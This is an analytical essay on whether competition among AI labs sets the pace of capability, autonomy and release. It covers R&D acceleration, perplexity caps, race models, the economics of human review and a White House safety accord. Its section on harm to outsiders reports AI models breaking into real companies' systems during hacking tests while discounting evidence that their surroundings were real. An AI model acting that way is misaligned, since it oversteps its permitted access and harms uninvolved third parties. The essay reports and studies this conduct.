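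Public models may make the race look closer than it is. 机器之心 describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Without comparable scores for the two November models, outsiders can't tell how far ahead the leader is.

Even so, there is strong evidence that no single lab can hold down the general level of capability. At least two others could keep advancing without it, and each has reasons to do so.

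### Buyers who settle for less

Many customers don't need the most capable model. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus, and a failure costs the buyer *F* dollars. The average cost of a task is then $(1 + 0.35*F*) with Ergo and $(10 + 0.15*F*) with Opus, so Opus is cheaper only if a failure costs more than $45. A failure may cost a company tidying up old code much less than that, but it costs a bank changing its payment software far more.

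A buyer who can detect failures cheaply can also try Ergo on every task and use Opus only for the failures. The average cost is then $4.50, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything. Together they would complete at least 85% of the tasks, because Opus would still attempt every task that Ergo failed. DoorDash divides its code reviews on the same principle.

Competition does not push every AI product to the frontier, because a firm can choose to sell a weaker model and still do well. The capability of any one product is therefore fairly open. Weaker products don't lower the frontier, since buyers for whom failures are expensive will still pay for better models. Cheap models could slow the frontier if they took so much revenue that investors stopped funding expensive ones. Anthropic's commitments suggest that its managers do not expect this.

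### How much the date can move

AI capabilities began improving faster before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the labs' shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

There is now some evidence of a second acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress in that period was already fast by Epoch AI's measure.

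*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the finding harder to check, but they are also a sign of how much Anthropic fears its rivals.

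METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. In its model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where computing means the capacity that researchers use for experiments. If AI doubled effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 46% faster. Progress would be twice as fast if the lab also doubled its computing for experiments, which it would have good reason to do. The disagreement matters for policy because governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas.

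In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment.

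A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of the research, or if it began to matter more during the autumn. Google also had reason to sound calm in a risk report and confident in a product interview. METR's inquiry is better evidence because outsiders carried it out, but it covers only one company, so it is too early to assume that every lab has doubled its pace.

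If the pace did double, a level of capability that was three years away would arrive in eighteen months. So the date depends on how labs use AI in research and how much computing they give to experiments. But a single lab can change the date only a little. If the leader is four months ahead and stops, the frontier stands still for about four months, or slightly longer if others were learning from its releases. If the second-place lab stops, it delays the frontier only if the leader feels less pressure and slows down too.

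### Why models are so good at code

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A model writes a program, the computer tests it, and within seconds the training process can reward whatever worked. Computers can also check the answers to many mathematics problems. A history lesson is harder to assess, because teachers may disagree about whether it was good and its effect on the pupil may take years to appear.

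Pachocki confirms that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* links the shift towards reinforcement learning to large gains in hard mathematics and software engineering.

Labs also have a financial incentive to build AI that programs well, because software companies pay well for it and labs can use it in their own research. Mathematics has fewer paying customers, but it gives labs a good way to train and test reasoning. Labs have less incentive to develop abilities that are hard to check and have few paying customers. Helping a poor country's health ministry plan vaccinations might save many lives, but the ministry can't pay a lab as much as a software company can. Judging whether a safety argument is sound is also hard to score, and much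 of the benefit goes to people who buy nothing from the lab.

Labs can still choose which capabilities to emphasize. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but it prioritizes self-improvement and automated alignment research. OpenAI has kept its competitive position without developing its models' mathematical research ability as far as it could.

How much labs can choose which abilities improve depends on which stage of training produces the gains. Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, tends to raise many abilities together, while in later training a lab picks the tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress came from later training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve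 again with GPT-5.3. If that continues, abilities that nobody pays for may improve too, though probably less than coding.

A charity or government that wanted AI to have a neglected ability could pay experts to write tasks and develop a reliable way of marking the answers. Labs could then train on the tasks at little extra cost. This would be much cheaper than trying to change the general level of capability, and no lab would have to give up sales.

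### Could the labs agree on a ceiling?

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that stopping the development of superintelligence would be almost impossible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. By November 2026 Altman and Brockman were proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin reports that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

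The proposal relies on a measure called perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining loss, which labs usually quote, is the logarithm of perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures while acknowledging that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but finds three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

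Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), so a tightening cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss progress made in other ways.

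Kaplan also argues that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model trained never to write the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give any token containing Z a probability of zero, and a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the lab's training code and data.

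Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposes that labs also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but a perplexity cap could still slow progress even if it didn't stop it. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the leading labs' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a year's progress would take almost two years under a cap.

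Some of that delay might disappear when the cap ended, because labs would keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use in full. If efficiency continued to improve sixfold a year, after a one-year cap a lab could train a model with one-sixth of the computing it would have needed before. Larsen and colleagues therefore also want limits on research into pretraining methods. They still favour the cap as proposed, provided a competent third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and the labs could improve the rules later.

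The ceiling would also have to cover open-weight developers. If they were eight months behind the leaders and kept improving their models, anyone could download a model as capable as the leaders' eight months later, and general capability would soon rise past the ceiling.

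## Does competition make autonomous AI inevitable?

A lab can build a very capable model and still leave every action to a person. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool AI and gave Google Maps as an example. The app scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent AI would make the same calculation and then drive the car. Many products fall between the two, such as an office assistant that answers routine emails itself but asks before it signs a contract.

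### Human time as the bottleneck

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agents, partly because people slow AI down. Suppose a process takes two hours, one for the software and one for a person to check its work. Software that runs ten times faster cuts the total to 66 minutes, but faster software alone can't cut it below an hour. Removing the person then cuts the total from 66 minutes to six, making the process eleven times faster. The gain from removing people therefore grows as AI improves.

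Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about cleaning. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm works faster but still has to be in the room. A robot that needs no cleaner removes that limit, and a factory could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think this applies to virtually every job, and that AI will therefore assist workers only until it can replace them.

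Both arguments depend on human time becoming the bottleneck as AI gets cheaper and faster. People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used software to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes as trivial as a misclick were deciding more and more games.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act.

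The evidence for this second argument is mixed. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting fixed text, which involves no action in the world. But progress sped up in 2024, around when labs turned to reinforcement learning, as we would expect if Gwern's argument were right. Buyers also care about what a system might do wrong. A bank might prefer software that can't move money, even if it analyses accounts slightly less well than software that can. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

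### What would the alternatives cost?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task. One might design a molecule, another plan an experiment, and a third look for flaws in the plan. Together they could do everything people want from a general agent, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing broad goals of its own.

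Leaving decisions to people would be the greatest disadvantage where speed matters. Drexler accepts that competition favours direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, where a person would react too slowly. He expects little disadvantage in slower work, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He also expects competition to favour bounded systems, since anything a system does outside its task wastes resources. That seems right for a translation service, but less clear for a company that wants one assistant to handle whatever comes up.

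*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. It would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

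A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe. Its training method would mark most text as something a person claimed, so that the model does not treat it as fact, and would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. To get past the guardrail, a dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce such a model if these models are rare to begin with and training behaves as assumed. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

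Nobody has measured how a Scientist AI's performance would compare with a standard model's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he expects it to be more capable than a standard model trained on the same data and computing power, because it would learn causes and so cope better with unfamiliar situations. But it would be trained without reinforcement learning, which contributed to large gains in programming. Bengio would instead train it on records of agents' actions and their results, and it is unclear how much of those gains this would recover. A full-scale model would cost billions of dollars, while his non-profit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee.

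Bengio expects buyers to want more than a system that only answers questions. After building the guardrail, he plans to build agents on top of the predictor because the world is demanding them. His proposal would therefore change how agents work and what checks them more than whether people use them.

Economists such as Anton Korinek hold that society can steer innovation towards AI that assists workers. Taxes are one way to do this. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, the employer pays another $12,500 in payroll tax, and untaxed software could do the job for $55,000. The employer saves $7,500 by automating, even though the software uses more resources than the worker did. Taxing both equally would keep the worker in the job without wasting resources. If the software's price fell to $20,000, keeping the worker would cost $30,000 a year in lost efficiency. This could still be worthwhile if the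 government had no good way to compensate people who lost their jobs, but the loss would grow as AI got cheaper.

### When does human review pay?

Suppose an agent does a task for $2 and makes a serious error 2% of the time. A person can review the work for $30, which cuts the error rate to 0.5%. If an error costs *L* dollars, the average cost of a task is $(2 + 0.02*L*) without review and $(32 + 0.005*L*) with it. Review saves money only if 0.015*L* is greater than 30, which means an error costs more than $2,000.

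If the company bears only a quarter of the loss and strangers bear the rest, it will pay for review only when an error costs more than $8,000 in total. If an error costs $5,000, a $30 review prevents $75 of expected harm but saves the company less than $19. The company will skip the review, although society would be better off with it.

| Situation | Errors without and with human review | Total loss above which the company pays for review |
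|---|---|---|
| Company bears the whole loss | 2% and 0.5% | $2,000 |
| Company bears a quarter | 2% and 0.5% | $8,000 |
| Software has already caught half of the errors | 1% and 0.5% | $6,000 |
| Software has caught half, and company bears a quarter | 1% and 0.5% | $24,000 |
| Agent is ten times more reliable | 0.2% and 0.05% | $20,000 |

Better agents and cheap automated checks both weaken the case for human review because they leave fewer errors to catch. Cutting back on review is reasonable when the company bears the losses from the errors that remain. But when people outside the company bear most of those losses, it may stop paying for review long before review stops being worthwhile overall.

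A company can also review only the riskiest work. If software could pick out the tenth of tasks that contained 80% of the errors, reviewing just those would cost an average of $3 per task across all tasks. It would prevent 1.2 errors per hundred tasks, so it would save money whenever an error cost more than $250. An AI that reliably estimated its own uncertainty would therefore make human oversight much cheaper. Bengio wants his predictor to estimate how reliable its answers are, which could help.

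### How much agents can do alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested whether agents could complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. The 240 projects covered 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. People compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

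This increase is large enough to change what a client should do. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $10, judging the result costs $20, and the client pays a professional $200 if the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first would cost $225 on average, more than going straight to the professional. At 41.3%, it would cost about $147. But the client still needs someone to judge the result, because the agent fails more often than it succeeds. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that involve dealing with other people, so the rate for whole jobs is probably lower.

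METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In METR's original results, that length doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

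Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful (also reported by Newsroom America). Real work also seems harder than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

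These results support the claim that agents will do more and more work alone, especially where a computer can check the answer. They are weaker evidence that people will soon stop directing the work, since someone still has to decide what is worth doing.

### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. By April 2026 pull requests per developer had roughly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

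The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

Human time became the bottleneck, and the company responded mostly by using less of it for each change. Towards the end of the study, it began to let software approve some changes. Gwern and Barnett and colleagues would expect both responses.

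The company had some reason to think this was safe. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a crude measure that can miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and pushed its staff to use them, so other firms may change more slowly.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects run by AI developers and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. People were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review changes written with AI than other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

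### When agents harm outsiders

Some of the clearest examples of harm to outsiders came from the labs' own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

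Other labs had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. METR investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The break-ins are an externality because the companies whose systems the models entered had not bought anything from the labs or agreed to take part in the tests. In the review example, suppose an error does $100,000 of damage to another company and the lab pays 1% of it. A $30 review would prevent $1,500 of expected harm but save the lab only $15.

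The incidents show that an agent can harm people who had no part in deciding how much freedom to give it. But there is no evidence that the labs skipped a check to save money, and a configuration mistake could also happen in a lab without rivals. A lab may also bear more of the harm than it first appears, because its reputation can suffer. Tests of hacking ability provide little evidence about how often customers' agents harm strangers.

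### Routine work, high-stakes work and final authority

Competition probably makes a high level of autonomy inevitable for routine work. A company that paid $30 to review each $2 task would have costs sixteen times as high as a rival that skipped the review. If errors are cheap and easy to correct, few customers would pay the difference. A government could slow the change with taxes or rules, but companies subject to them would lose business wherever customers could buy the same service abroad.

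The outcome is more open for high-stakes work. If an error would cost a company $1 million, a $30 review saves it $15,000 on average, so competition favours keeping the reviewer. The danger is greatest when others bear the loss. In those cases, autonomy depends heavily on whether the law makes companies pay for the harm or requires a human check. Drexler notes that oversight of medical experiments is already mandatory, and a lab doesn't lose customers by following a rule that binds all its competitors.

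The main exception is tasks that move too fast for people to approve each action, such as high-frequency trading and missile defence. Firms and armies that insist on approving each one will probably lose. They can still set limits in advance, or have a second system block dangerous actions, as Bengio proposes.

Competition puts the least pressure on people to give up final authority over an organisation, such as the power to choose its strategy or replace its managers. Drexler expects senior people to keep this power, because strategic decisions are rarely urgent and leaders can choose among options that AI suggests. If a board takes a week to approve a project that then takes two years, removing the board would save less than 1% of the time. If companies without boards double in size every year, and the delay slows growth proportionally, then by the earlier formula for market share, companies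 with human boards would take more than 400 years to fall from half of the market to 5%.

Faster AI weakens this argument. If agents could carry out the same project in two weeks, the board's week would be a third of the total, and the same fall would take about 13 years. Boards could avoid much of the delay by approving general plans and leaving the details to agents, but they would know less about what they had approved. The reviewers at the software company could still reject any change that reached them, but they approved more and more changes without comment. A board could likewise keep its legal authority but have little influence over what the company does.

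## Does competition fix how fast AI is released?

The development, release and adoption of an AI agent can happen at different speeds. Suppose a lab finishes an autonomous agent in January and tests it until March before selling it, and a bank that buys it waits another two years before letting it decide on loans. Rival labs put pressure on the lab to develop and release the agent quickly, but the bank's staff, lawyers and regulators largely determine how quickly the bank adopts it.

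### Racing to finish first

Most formal models of AI races are about development. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

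Suppose two teams both know that one leads in skill by *d*. If the leader chooses care *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how much a team minds losing. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the most care it can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing half as much, that limit would rise to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60%.

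Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger. Better information about rivals can too, because a team that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a race might speed up development from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the calculation, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

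When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint profit, each would spend 0.06% of its computing on this research, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

Delaying release by a month makes everyone safer because safety researchers have longer to learn before more dangerous models arrive. If all three labs wait, their chances of winning the prize don't change, and each loses only 0.25% of its expected value by getting its profits a month later. A lab that waits alone loses another 2.5% because it is less likely to win, for a total of 2.75%. It also gets only a third of the reduction in danger, since its rivals' models are as dangerous as before. A month's delay therefore has to improve safety 33 times as much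 to be worthwhile for a lab acting alone as for three labs acting together.

In general, a racing lab waits another month only if a delay by every lab would reduce the accumulated risk by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds. With Gan's figures, this threshold is 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, it is *r*, or 0.25%.

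These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing on research. Nobody has measured how much an early arrival is worth, so Gan chose the value of *κ* that would make labs behave as assumed. Of the 8.25%, discounting and the shared danger account for only 0.75%, and the prize makes up the rest because *κ* was chosen that way. Gan therefore assumed the racing speed and derived only the speed under the common rule.

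| Case | Computing spent on research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs, *κ* halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

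Halving *κ* slows the race about as much as a common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year. So the size of the problem depends heavily on *κ*, and nobody knows its value.

The direction of the result is more robust. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%. But if that chance is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes labs choose the assumed 50%, because discounting and the shared danger alone would lead them to choose more. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10%, though those estimates don't assume development at full speed. If the surveys are right, the model still predicts a race, but the prize doesn't cause it.

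The table also suggests that more labs make the race faster. According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for a fixed pool of resources, more of which goes towards speed when it is divided among more firms. In Gan's model, each new lab instead brings its own computing. If each also adds its own risk, individual labs may do less research as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

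### One lab's restraint and everyone's findings

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction all three could achieve together. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab's own models. If the rivals had not slowed at all, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%.

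Sharing research would slow the labs much more. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's work would also advance every other lab's models, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own small gain from earlier profits. In Gan's model, labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to.

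This works only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan doesn't consider that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. The result also doesn't explain why a leading lab would agree to give up its lead.

### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace once and keeps to it, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

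In a hypothetical example, developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, and a rival developing at full speed subtracts 30. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to match it, each firm's growth falls by 5 points, to 5% a year. If only one slows, its growth falls by 20 points, so its profits shrink by 10% a year.

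The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety research. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the firms race. If it is above 20%, permanent racing isn't stable, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 5% and 20%, either outcome can last, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. But if safety research starts far enough behind, the leader races anyway.

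The middle range of risk offers more hope than the earlier game between labs A and B, because a believable promise can change a rival's best choice. In the earlier game, A gained by cutting safety whatever B did. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down. Such statements could help the labs settle on restraint if they believe they are in the middle range, but will have no effect if they believe the risk is lower.

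Restraint also depends on how quickly a firm can discover that its rival has sped up. In the same example, with a discount rate of 20% a year and a 6% risk of disaster, restraint lasts only if firms learn of each other's progress within about five months. If the risk is 10%, restraint can last even if they take more than two years to find out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes races more dangerous because teams decide only once and can't use what they learn to deter rivals.

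Releasing models slowly can therefore make it harder to develop them slowly. A lab that holds back a model to test it, out of caution for the public, also leaves its rivals guessing how far ahead it is. The lab could avoid this by disclosing what the model can do before selling it.

### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play as companies in a two-player race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved one step, or unsafe development, which moved 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything,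 with a probability equal to the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to choose unsafe even at 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe would get 59 units each, and two who always chose unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who chose unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win by half a step and could expect about 99.

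Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60% (standardised difference −0.03), although the researchers had predicted they would be. The standardised differences between the 10% group and the other two were small to moderate, at 0.34 and 0.32. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

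The clearest pattern came from an unplanned analysis, in which the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

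The experiment is reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's carelessness. It can't show that competition caused the carelessness, because every player had a rival. It also left out the shared danger in Gan's model, since only a winner could suffer a setback.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, along with versions for three to five players. They found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to risk, to opponents and to being ahead. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the same game could change a model's choices. The results are therefore a poor guide to how AI agents would behave if a lab let them set its pace.

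### What labs have done with finished models

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a clear case of a lab holding back a model. In April 2026 the company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and released it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

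The wait lasted about two months, in a year when Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. The company could wait partly because it was ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A limited release also needs less computing capacity than a general one, so caution may not have been the only motive. The company kept developing new models while it waited, so the case provides little evidence about whether a lab can slow its research.

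If the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 13 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model loses about a third of its market value when its release is delayed by two months, and more than 90% when it is delayed by a year. Even with competition, a leading lab can therefore delay a release by weeks or a few months, but probably not by a year unless its rivals wait too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Under Anthropic's conditional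 promise to match its rivals' protection, described earlier, stronger safeguards at rival labs can lead Anthropic to strengthen its own.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat to race if a rival races can keep both firms slow. OpenAI's clause could deter carelessness in the same way, but only if OpenAI's response would hurt rivals. A small developer with little to lose might release a dangerous model anyway and give OpenAI a reason to relax. Anthropic's promise avoids this problem but may never take effect, because a single careless rival would release Anthropic from it.

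### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. It also agreed to use an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards.

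The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was sticking with self-regulation.

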